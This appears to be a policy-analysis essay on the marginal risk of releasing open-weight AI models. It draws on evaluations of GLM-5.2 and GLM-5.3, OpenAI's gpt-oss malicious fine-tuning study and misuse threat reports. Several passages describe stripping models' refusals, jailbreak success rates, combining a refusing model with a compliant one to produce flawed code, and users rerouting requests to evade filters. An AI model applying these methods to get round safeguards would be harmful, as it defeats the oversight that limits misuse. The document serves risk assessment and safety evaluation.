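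The main objection to the example of the 1,000 people is the low price of using a hosted model. Giving GLM-5.2 10 million tokens to read and getting 1 million back would cost $18.40. Someone would have to do this about 12,000 times before buying the processors became cheaper, even if electricity were free. If hosting lets 250 of the 1,000 people use A, then A leads to 2.5 successful crimes and B adds only 0.5.

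But a host can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. If hosts stop 200 of those 250 people before they succeed, A leads to only 0.5 successes and B adds 2.5. The risk B adds therefore depends heavily on how well hosts police their customers. People can also rent computers and run their own copy of the model on them. The company that owns the machines may then know who is paying but not see what they ask the model to do.

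A lower price also lets each person try more often. Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time and an attacker has $200 to spend. At $20 an attempt, the attacker can try 10 times and has a 9.6% chance of at least one success. At $2, the attacker can try 100 times and has a 63% chance. This assumes the attempts are independent and the attacker can easily tell when one has worked. A hacker often can, but someone trying to make a pathogen might have to spend weeks in a laboratory checking each answer, so cheaper tokens would help much less.

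*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic had GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.2's successor, combine two publicly known flaws, one of them in the Chrome browser, into a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of software flaws). This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 at Z.AI's own prices. One success doesn't show how often such attempts fail, but at that price an attacker could afford many failures.

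### How quickly a given ability gets cheaper

If A will soon be as cheap as B, withholding B because of its low price only briefly delays access at that price. But it is hard to estimate how quickly the price of an ability falls, because the estimate depends on which later model is judged equivalent to an earlier one.

The size of the price drop since GPT-4 depends on which model is treated as its replacement. Solaiman and colleagues compared GPT-4, which cost $30 per million output tokens, with two of the best open models of early 2025, Llama 3.1 at $16 and DeepSeek v3 at $1.10. The price fell by almost half if Llama 3.1 is the replacement, and by a factor of 27 if DeepSeek v3 is.

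The price per token can also stay the same while the cost of a finished task falls. According to Digital Applied, Z.AI charged the same for GLM-5.2 as for GLM-5.1, although GLM-5.2 scored 81 on a test of command-line work, up from 63.5. A task can also cost more at the same price per token, since some models use many more tokens than others to reach an answer.

Claims that one model matches another for less money therefore need checking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agentic work, in which a model carries out a series of actions, and cost roughly half as much to run. Two security companies had also found it about level with leading American models on their tests. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was less capable at hacking than either model and closer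 to Opus 4.6, from February, so part of the apparent saving was the usual fall in the price of a level of performance that an older model had already reached.

### When the second model is stronger

A cheaper or higher-scoring model adds little risk if something other than price or capability is what limits misuse. Solaiman and colleagues point out that AI-generated disinformation has an effect only if it reaches people. A propagandist who has plenty of false articles but no readers gains little from a model that writes better ones.

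The same is true within a task that has several steps. Suppose an attacker must complete all four steps of an attack. With A, an unskilled attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three steps and a 1% chance of completing the last.

| Model | Calculation | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 | 0.7% |
| B, if it raises the first step from 90% to 100% | 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 | 0.8% |
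| B, if it raises the last step from 1% to 11% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.11 | 8% |

In both cases, B improves one step by 10 percentage points, which raises its average score across the four steps from about 68% to 70%. But the danger hardly changes in one case and becomes 11 times as great in the other. If the last step required a laboratory that the attacker could not enter, neither improvement would help the attacker.

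The bottleneck may also differ from person to person. An expert who can always do the last step without help already has a 73% chance of completing the attack with A. A model that is better at the last step would at most save that expert some time, while one that is better at the first step would raise the chance to 81%. So the same model could add a great deal of risk from novices and very little from experts, or the reverse.

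Small improvements in accuracy at each step can also add up over a long task. If a model can't recover from mistakes and gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 32-step task 3% of the time. At 95% a step, it completes the task 19% of the time. This may help explain why a model can perform almost as well as other models on short tasks but much worse on long ones.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.2 on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the model showed technical depth comparable to closed models on shorter, well-defined tasks but completed none of the scenarios. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2 mainly struggled to carry out long chains of dependent steps, and that its techniques were otherwise about as sophisticated as the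 closed models'. A successor could therefore add a lot of risk without learning any new hacking technique, just by making fewer mistakes during a long attack.

GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August 2026, seems to have removed at least part of this bottleneck. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at some multistage attacks when Irregular tested it. Anthropic also ran it on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

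Anthropic's internal test of a related skill, taking control of a running program, was harder. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the tasks and Mythos on 6%. Kumari reports that GLM-5.2 succeeded on none. Even a rise from 0% to 4% would matter a great deal to an attacker who needs only one success and can choose among many targets. But these rates are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 3% would fail all of them about one time in 20.

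*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, suggested that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat, because K3 had never gained full control of a program in its tests. That result was good evidence about K3 but much weaker evidence about a stronger model, which might get past the step where K3 had failed. Anthropic's later results suggest that GLM-5.3 did get past it.

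Z.AI seems to have thought the difference between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 mattered. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3, delaying its weights by two weeks, although GLM-5.2's weights were already public. The delay would have achieved very little if the older model had already made every serious attack possible.

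In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) presented Anthropic's findings and concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they acknowledged that defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion about malicious hackers because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But CAISI, which does not sell models, also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

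### When the second model is easier to modify

Anyone with a model's weights can change them, but some models are easier to change than others. Criminals can ignore a model's licence, but it matters more to the companies and volunteers who make software for running and adapting the model. GLM-5.2 has the MIT licence, which permits almost any use and may lead to better tools that criminals can use too. Alibaba gave the smaller models in its Qwen2 series permissive licences and put more restrictions on the larger ones, which may slow the growth of tools for the larger models.

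Size is a more serious obstacle. Solaiman and colleagues report that retraining all of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 41 H100s, which cost about $1 million. Methods that change only part of a model cost much less, as does renting the hardware for a few days instead of buying it. Even so, many more people can experiment with a model that fits on one processor, and free software and courses make this easier.

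Models also differ in how well their safeguards survive modification. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, so developers can only hope to make doing so slow and expensive. People have already produced thousands of open text models altered specifically to stop them refusing requests.

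A more durable approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of subjects related to biological weapons. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it discarded many harmless documents. But an attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss didn't work. Filtering seems to work better for whole areas of science than for general habits such as refusing harmful requests. Nobody yet knows whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

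Two models with similar scores could be very different in practice. Suppose model A's developer removed most dangerous biology from its training data, while model B's developer left it in and trained B to refuse questions about it. Both models would give a novice very little help at release, but B would give far more once somebody removed its refusals. If A's training data had not been filtered either, and a copy of A with its refusals removed was already easy to download, B's weak safeguards would add much less risk.

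### What testers found about GLM-5.2's safeguards

GLM-5.2's safeguards looked weak in some tests and fairly strong in others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation in which the non-profit SaferAI gave the model tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test with it.

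SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability. The hacking comparison with Opus 4.7 is hard to interpret because the test was unfinished and refusals can hide what a model can do. But someone who wants to misuse a model and can't get around its refusals would get more help from a less capable model that complies.

CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of 10 tasks that involved developing exploits without an openly malicious purpose. The two evaluations are therefore compatible, since GLM-5.2 had some protection against openly malicious requests but very little against technical requests that didn't state a malicious purpose.

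CAISI also noted that these tests measured only how easily people could misuse the model through prompts, not by altering it. Anthropic removed the refusals from a copy of GLM-5.3. The released version had refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware, but the altered version refused only 6% of them. Kumari reports that the altered version could still do most of its normal work. Even with the released version, Anthropic got past the safeguards 64% of the time with one simple technique and 92% with another, Tom's Hardware reports.

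GLM-5.2 had already complied with all of CAISI's exploit tasks, so GLM-5.3's weak safeguards probably added little risk by themselves. They mattered because they left the newer model's greater ability open to misuse. Tom's Hardware points out that running an altered copy of the full GLM-5.3 takes an enormous amount of computing power. That limits individuals, but it is less of an obstacle for well-funded groups or anyone who can rent the hardware. It also applies less to the smaller Flash version, which refused 14% of harmful requests after Anthropic altered it.

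Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' developers can still fix these flaws.

### When people use two models together

Comparing two models can underestimate the danger if people use both. Williams and colleagues suspected that misusers could gain something by doing so, and an earlier experiment supports them. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether someone could combine a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that doesn't.

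One task was to write a working program that contained a deliberate security flaw. There were 100 programming problems, with three possible flaws for each. The capable model first wrote a secure program without being told about the flaw, and the weaker model then added it. Working alone, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded because it refused, and the open models mostly failed because they couldn't write a working program.

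| Open model | Best result alone | Result with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The marginal risk of an open model in this experiment depends on what else people can use. If Claude 3 Opus were the only other model, publishing Llama 2 70B would raise the success rate from 0% to about 43%. If Mistral 7B were already public, people could reach 50% without Llama 2 70B, so publishing it would add little unless it could solve problems that Mistral could not.

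A stronger model can also add risk when people combine it with weaker ones. With only the open models, the best success rate was about 25%. Adding Claude 3 Opus nearly doubled it, even though Opus wrote only secure programs. Its developer could have tested it thoroughly for misuse and found nothing wrong. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing a model after release, since someone might combine it with any later model in a new way.

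These results are only a rough guide to real attacks. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming problems, and GPT-4 judged the answers because hiring security experts would have cost too much. The models are also old. Jones and colleagues expected combinations to become more dangerous as both kinds of model improved, and their figures for Llama 2 70B fit that expectation. But Mixtral, the most successful open model on its own, gained only 6 points when combined with Claude 3 Opus. As open models become able to do more whole tasks without refusing, attackers may need a second model less often.

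### When a safer model draws people away from a worse one

A second model can also reduce harm if people use it instead of a more dangerous one. Suppose that 1,000 casual misusers succeed 1% of the time with model A, and 100 determined ones succeed 5% of the time. That makes 15 successes on average, 10 of them by casual misusers. Model B then comes out with better safeguards. Because it is better at ordinary work, 600 of the casual misusers switch to it, and the success rate of those 600 falls to 0.1%. The casual misusers now have 4.6 successes on average instead of 10.

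The determined misusers remove B's safeguards and use its greater ability. If their success rate rises from 5% to 8%, the total falls to 12.6, so releasing B reduced the harm. If it rises to 12%, the total is 16.6, and the release increased the harm. The argument for a safer replacement is therefore strongest when B is much more attractive for everyday use and only slightly more dangerous once someone has removed its safeguards.

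CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, though much more often than American ones. Someone who switched to it from one of those Chinese models and used it as released might get less help with something dangerous. But GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model of its time, so people who removed its safeguards could get more help.

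People also have to want to switch to the newer model, and some may not. For example, the training data for version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, a series of open image models, had been filtered to remove sexual images, while version 1.5 could still produce them. The more effective the filter was, the more reason people who wanted such images had to keep using version 1.5.

Version 1.5 remained usable for this purpose. In 2024, when version 2.0 was already out, Jones and colleagues used an editing model built on 1.5 to add nudity to pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 3. DALL-E 3 refused to produce nude images, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone made unrealistic ones, but together they produced realistic ones. The three researchers' choice of model doesn't measure how many members of the public switched, but it does show that an older model may remain just as useful to the people who cause the most concern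 after a safer one is released, and that a better closed model can make the older one more useful. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

A developer that releases a safer version of its own model can encourage casual users to switch by asking hosting sites to remove the old one, and can still let researchers who need the old version apply for access. If the older model belongs to a rival, the developer can only try to make its own model good enough that most people stop using the rival's.

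## How a new model is tested against those already public

A developer that wants to know how much danger a new open model would add has to find out before release, while it can still hold the model back. OpenAI made one of the most detailed public attempts to measure this before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, on 5 August 2025. It studied the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and concluded that it would add very little to the danger from models that people could already download.

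In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the model further until it reached OpenAI's High level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. It answered no to both. OpenAI used a pre-AI baseline as well as a post-AI one because High is meant to be a fixed level, whereas the best open models change from month to month.

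### Why OpenAI tested a more dangerous version of its model

Developers of earlier open models often reported how reliably the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this is not enough, because a determined attacker would first remove the model's refusals and perhaps train it further on the dangerous subject. The OpenAI team therefore did both to a copy of gpt-oss, a process they call malicious fine-tuning, then tested the altered copy and kept it private.

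One of their tests consists of long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. Human experts score about 20% on it. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than the experts. Someone who tested only the released model could have mistaken its refusals for ignorance.

The team imitated an attacker with expertise in machine learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They excluded attackers who could build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, because those attackers would gain little from the release. Few criminals have the resources the team assumed, so the test was demanding.

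METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods, points out that a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss-120b heavily for legitimate reasons and publish the result for others to build on. OpenAI's assumptions did not cover that case. Casper and colleagues note that even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken a model's safeguards. They also report more than 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, so many people have had the chance to modify it.

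### What OpenAI compared it with, and what it found

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It also compared it with a version of o3, its own closed model, that did not refuse requests. The public could not use that version, but its results gave a rough upper limit on what people might get out of a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level, so a model weaker than o3 should be below it too.

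The team ran four biology tests of its own, and it worked with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, on four more.

| Test | What it measures | Altered gpt-oss and the open models | Altered gpt-oss and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | About level with Kimi K2 | 1 point higher |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
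| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about making biological weapons | Within noise of all three | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed | Clearly better than all three | Lower |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Specialist biology, including virology | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | About the same |

In cybersecurity, the altered model scored below o3 on every test. None of the models, o3 included, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

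The team did not run the rival open models on the cyber tests, because even the best models then released were well below the High level. The cyber results therefore support the claim that gpt-oss was not very dangerous in absolute terms. They don't show how it compared with models people could already download, so OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk depends on the biology results.

### How far the results support "minimal marginal risk"

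Wallace and colleagues wrote that their biology results showed a "minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models". An obvious objection is that elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, was very unequal. They worked hard to improve the model they were testing against three others, but gave those three none of the extra training and did not apply the same tools to them.

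This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Suppose that gpt-oss and a rival both score 40 on some test as released, and that fine-tuning raises gpt-oss to 50, giving it a lead of 10 points. If the same fine-tuning would have raised the rival to 48, gpt-oss adds only 2 points to what an attacker could achieve. If it would have raised the rival to 55, gpt-oss adds nothing on this test. Wallace and colleagues make the same point when they say that a rival that beats their model despite these disadvantages is probably more capable.

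OpenAI says it did not have the capacity to fine-tune every rival model. This unequal elicitation is a reason to think that OpenAI underestimated how dangerous the existing open models already were, which matters when assessing total risk, but not that it underestimated what its own release would add.

Wallace and colleagues did make one fairer comparison, between gpt-oss as released, without web browsing, and the other open models as released. On most tests, at least one of the other models scored at or near the same level as gpt-oss. But models with similar scores at release may differ after fine-tuning, and the researchers list ease of fine-tuning among the differences they did not measure.

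The researchers also may not have found the worst that gpt-oss could do. They used fairly little training data and simple tools. They did not add back the dangerous biology material they had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not combine gpt-oss with other models, although Jones and colleagues had already shown that two models together can do harm that neither can do alone. A better-equipped attacker might be able to do more harm with gpt-oss, and perhaps with competing models.

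The TroubleshootingBench results are harder to reconcile with a minimal addition. The unaltered gpt-oss also did significantly better than the rival models on this test, so the extra fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation. Biologists wrote out procedures they had used in the laboratory that could not be found online, then described what would happen if someone performed a step wrongly. A model therefore couldn't simply have memorised the answers. If failed experiments usually stop novices, a clear lead on this one test could matter more than three near ties on the others. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the release might contribute "a small amount" of new biological capability, which summarises their results more carefully than "minimal" does.

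Test scores also leave out the cost of running a model. Gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek R1 needs eight processors with more memory each. Some people who could not run R1 privately could therefore run gpt-oss-120b.

### How quickly the baseline goes out of date

Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking are missing from the SecureBio results because they came out after that part of the study was finished. OpenAI's baseline was therefore out of date when it published gpt-oss. Including the two models might have reduced or erased gpt-oss's lead of 3 to 5 points.

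A developer whose results look bad could improve them by waiting a few months and repeating the comparison with newer rivals. Its model would seem to add less each time, even though it had not changed. This would be legitimate if the developer really wanted to know what the release would add on the new date. But the developer should publish the earlier result too, so readers can see how much of the improvement came from other companies' releases.

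Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI's approach uses a "moving target", relies on internal rules and lacks external oversight. The "moving target" objection applies to the comparison with other open models, but not to the question of whether gpt-oss could reach the High level. The objection about oversight is a little too strong, because outsiders reviewed the methods, although they had no power over the release. Özcan and colleagues also report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. By then gpt-oss was part of the baseline, so either company could have used OpenAI's release to argue that its own model added little.

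### Why "within noise" does not mean "no increase"

When testers report that two models are within noise of each other, they mean that chance could easily explain the difference between the scores, but one model may still be more capable. One of SecureBio's tests, on problems in virology experiments, had 101 questions. A score of 50% on that test has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real advantage of 5 points. Averaging four tests reduces the noise, which is one reason to take the SecureBio lead seriously.

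A series of small gains can go undetected in tests like these. Suppose six open models come out one after another, and the true success rate on a set of dangerous questions rises by 4 percentage points with each new model, from 50% for the first to 70% for the last. Testers give each model 200 questions and compare its score with its predecessor's, using the usual statistical standard.

| Comparison | True gain | Chance that the test detects it |
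|---|---|---|
| Each model with the one before | 4 points | About 13% |
| The sixth model with the first | 20 points | About 99% |

If the testers used fresh questions for each of the five comparisons, then about half the time none of the five would detect anything. Each developer could honestly report no significant increase while risk creep added 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a single gain of 4 points, the testers would need roughly 2,400 questions for each model. (Giving both models the same questions reduces this number, because some questions are hard for every model.)

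Wallace and colleagues describe their estimates of marginal risk as noisy, and they warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach the High or Critical level without any one of them making a clear jump. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

To show that a new drug is not meaningfully worse than an old one, medical researchers first decide how large a difference would matter, then run a trial big enough to rule it out. An AI developer could do the same by deciding in advance how large an increase over existing models would be unacceptable, then testing the new model on enough questions to rule it out.

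Comparing a new model with the best of several rivals introduces another error. If three rivals are equally capable and each score has a typical random error of 5 points, the highest of the three will on average be about 4 points too high. This makes the best existing model look better than it is, so the new model seems to add less than it does. In OpenAI's study, different rivals came closest on different tests. It may be fair to count the best one each time, since an attacker can also switch models. But the attacker would have to know which model to use for each task, and some of those high scores may have been luck.

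Comparisons are less reliable still if a developer takes its rivals' scores from their own reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' efforts to draw out dangerous capabilities. Several companies reported no tests, and those that did used different rules. On hacking puzzles, for example, one company counted a problem as solved if its model succeeded in any of 30 attempts, while another allowed only 12. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would score about 79% under the first rule and 46% under the second. OpenAI avoided this problem in its biology comparison by running the rival models itself.

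### What METR could and could not check

OpenAI asked METR and other outside experts to review the study while it was under way. METR saw an early draft, a description of the training material and transcripts of an earlier trial on another OpenAI model. It made 17 recommendations, 6 of which it considered highly urgent. OpenAI counted 9 as adopted, while METR counted 8, perhaps because it regarded one of the urgent recommendations as only partly addressed.

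The review led OpenAI to correct an early version of ProtocolQA, which had overestimated the models' performance, and to test all the models again. The correction mattered because o3 had already beaten the human experts on the other three biology tests OpenAI used at the time. Much of the case that o3, and therefore gpt-oss, was below the High level could have depended on ProtocolQA.

OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to state clearly which results would put a model at the High level. OpenAI told METR that it considers test results together with likely threats, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

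Without those thresholds, outsiders can see from the published scores that the altered gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, but they can't check OpenAI's claim that o3 was below High. If a model has to beat experts on all four tests to count as High, o3 fell short, but if three are enough, o3 had already reached High and a slightly weaker model might have too. OpenAI's framework defines High in terms of "meaningful" help for novices, which doesn't settle how many tests a model has to pass.

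A secret threshold also makes it harder to tell how much the comparison with rivals affected the decision. If a future model came close to the High level, OpenAI could interpret the threshold more generously because similar models were already public, and nobody outside the company would know. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them unchanged between models. It suggests that a developer who needs to update them, for instance to include a new test, could share the new version with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins.

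METR's review had other limits. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it removed a comparison between the draft and the published study from its discussion of the thresholds at the request of OpenAI, which considers such drafts confidential.

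OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked for a review of its methods, not an independent repeat of the tests, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise to fine-tune a large model in this way. That is reasonable, but it meant the public had to trust OpenAI's figures at the only time those figures could affect the decision to release the model. Outsiders could fine-tune gpt-oss and its rivals in the same way once all the weights were public, but by then nobody could withdraw them.

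### How many developers do anything similar

Despite its gaps, OpenAI's study was unusual. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing tests were mostly designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose a numbered set of evaluation approaches and review 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the first four criteria, PE1 to PE4, and most met none of them.

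The developers of the other 36 families published much less evidence that could support a claim of low marginal risk. Those families were not necessarily dangerous, and some may have been far too weak to help with a serious attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the RAND review, along with Wallace and colleagues, when it calls testing under malicious fine-tuning "uncommon in practice". It adds that researchers still do not know how to rigorously estimate the worst that someone could do with a modified model.

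The RAND review ended before the strongest open releases of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Outside organisations published the comparisons, described earlier, of these models with existing ones. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, repeating part of what OpenAI did to gpt-oss. It is less clear whether Moonshot or Z.AI published its own comparison that accounted for such changes, although the framework Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI recommends testing for them.

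MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the US government should extend its voluntary review to open models. This would be another way to make these comparisons before release. A government tester could give the new model and its main rivals the same fine-tuning and tools, which OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to do.

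## What the record since earlier releases can show

Testing a model before release can show what people could do with it, but not what they will do. For evidence about behaviour, supporters of release often argue that developers published earlier models despite warnings and nothing terrible happened. A prediction of disaster that keeps failing should lose credibility, but how much depends on what people would have seen by now if it had been right.

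### The missing comparison world

A release can add harm even if total harm stays the same. Suppose that yearly harm was 14 units before model A came out and is still 14 a year later. During that year, banks may have improved their fraud checks, and software companies may have repaired thousands of flaws. If harm would have fallen to 10 without A, then A added 4 units.

Nobody can observe the world without A, so the record since A's release can show, at best, L(A), the present level of harm, and not how much the release changed it.

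The same problem affects arguments against release, since harm can rise for reasons unrelated to A. Warnings can also prevent the harm they predict. If hospitals and power companies prepared for attacks because experts had warned them about A, a year with little harm might not mean the warnings were wrong.

Each new release makes model A's effect harder to isolate. Once model B and several similar models are public, an investigator who finds a criminal's AI-written program often can't tell which model wrote it, or whether another model would have written it as well.

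### Why a few quiet years are weak evidence about rare disasters

Suppose A's release created a 10% chance of a catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through three years without one would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. So even if A were this dangerous, people would probably see three years pass without a catastrophe and doubt that the concern had been justified.

| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | No catastrophe in 3 years | In 10 years | In 30 years |
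|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

Three quiet years are fairly good evidence against a yearly chance of 50%, but not against 10%. At the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out only yearly chances above 63%. Ruling out a 10% chance would take 29 quiet years.

It is even harder to learn how much A changed the risk. If the yearly chance was 5% without A and A doubled it, three quiet years would happen 86% of the time without A and 73% of the time with it. Three quiet years would therefore barely help show whether A had doubled the risk.

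These figures hold only if harm follows quickly once people have access to the model. If an attacker needs two years to turn a model's advice into a working weapon, a three-year record can show harm only from attempts that began in the first year. The chance of having seen no harm then rises from 73% to 90%.

The record may also come mostly from models that were too weak to contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that tests clearly showed some of the company's 2025 models to be well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. If public models became capable enough only six months ago, the relevant record is six months long, and even with a 10% yearly risk of catastrophe, there would be about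 a 95% chance of seeing none in that period.

### Who can see misuse

A lack of reported harm may also mean that harm occurred but nobody reported it. Journalists, police and victims produce most incident reports, and victims can report AI-related harm only if they notice it and suspect that AI was involved. Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that people use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Incident reports can still refute a claim that a type of harm never happens, since one case is enough.

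The developer of a closed model can see more of how it is used, because requests pass through the developer's service. Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for biological research that could also support weapons development. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had published such evidence about its own platform before.

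In one case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's filters block such high-risk work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest ones, which Anthropic judged gave limited and mainly clerical help. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it describes the cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats" but of state-linked researchers evading its controls. It also examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

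Threat reports like this one can show what people attempt, how they avoid detection and where safeguards fail. They can't show how common misuse is, since Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says these aren't typical. They also can't show what the same people would have achieved with another company's model.

Another of the five cases shows how misuse can disappear from a developer's records without stopping. A platform serving dozens of life scientists used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator returned within days. If the rerouting had worked perfectly, Anthropic would have stopped seeing the dangerous requests even though the scientists were still making them.

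The developer of an open model may never know what people do with it on their own computers, as CBS News points out. Casper and colleagues say researchers struggle to track even how far open models spread. A search of Hugging Face finds more than 8,000 models with their refusals removed, but that number doesn't show what anyone has done with them.

Suppose 100 people misuse a closed model and 100 misuse an open-weight one, but investigators learn of 40 cases involving the closed model and 2 involving the open-weight one. The closed model would look 20 times as dangerous. A clean record is therefore least reassuring for open-weight models, where a mistake is also hardest to correct.

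Good logs are especially valuable when disasters are rare, because they can also record failed attempts, which are more common. If there are five serious attempts a year and each has a 2% chance of success, the yearly chance of a disaster is about 10%. After three years there would probably have been no disaster, but there would have been about 15 attempts, and a developer that could see them in its logs would have a much better idea of the danger.

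### What OpenAI learned from releasing GPT-2 in stages

In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use its language model GPT-2 to mass-produce misleading text. To build up a record before committing to a full release, it published a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions.

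| Release in 2019 | Size in parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not stated |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

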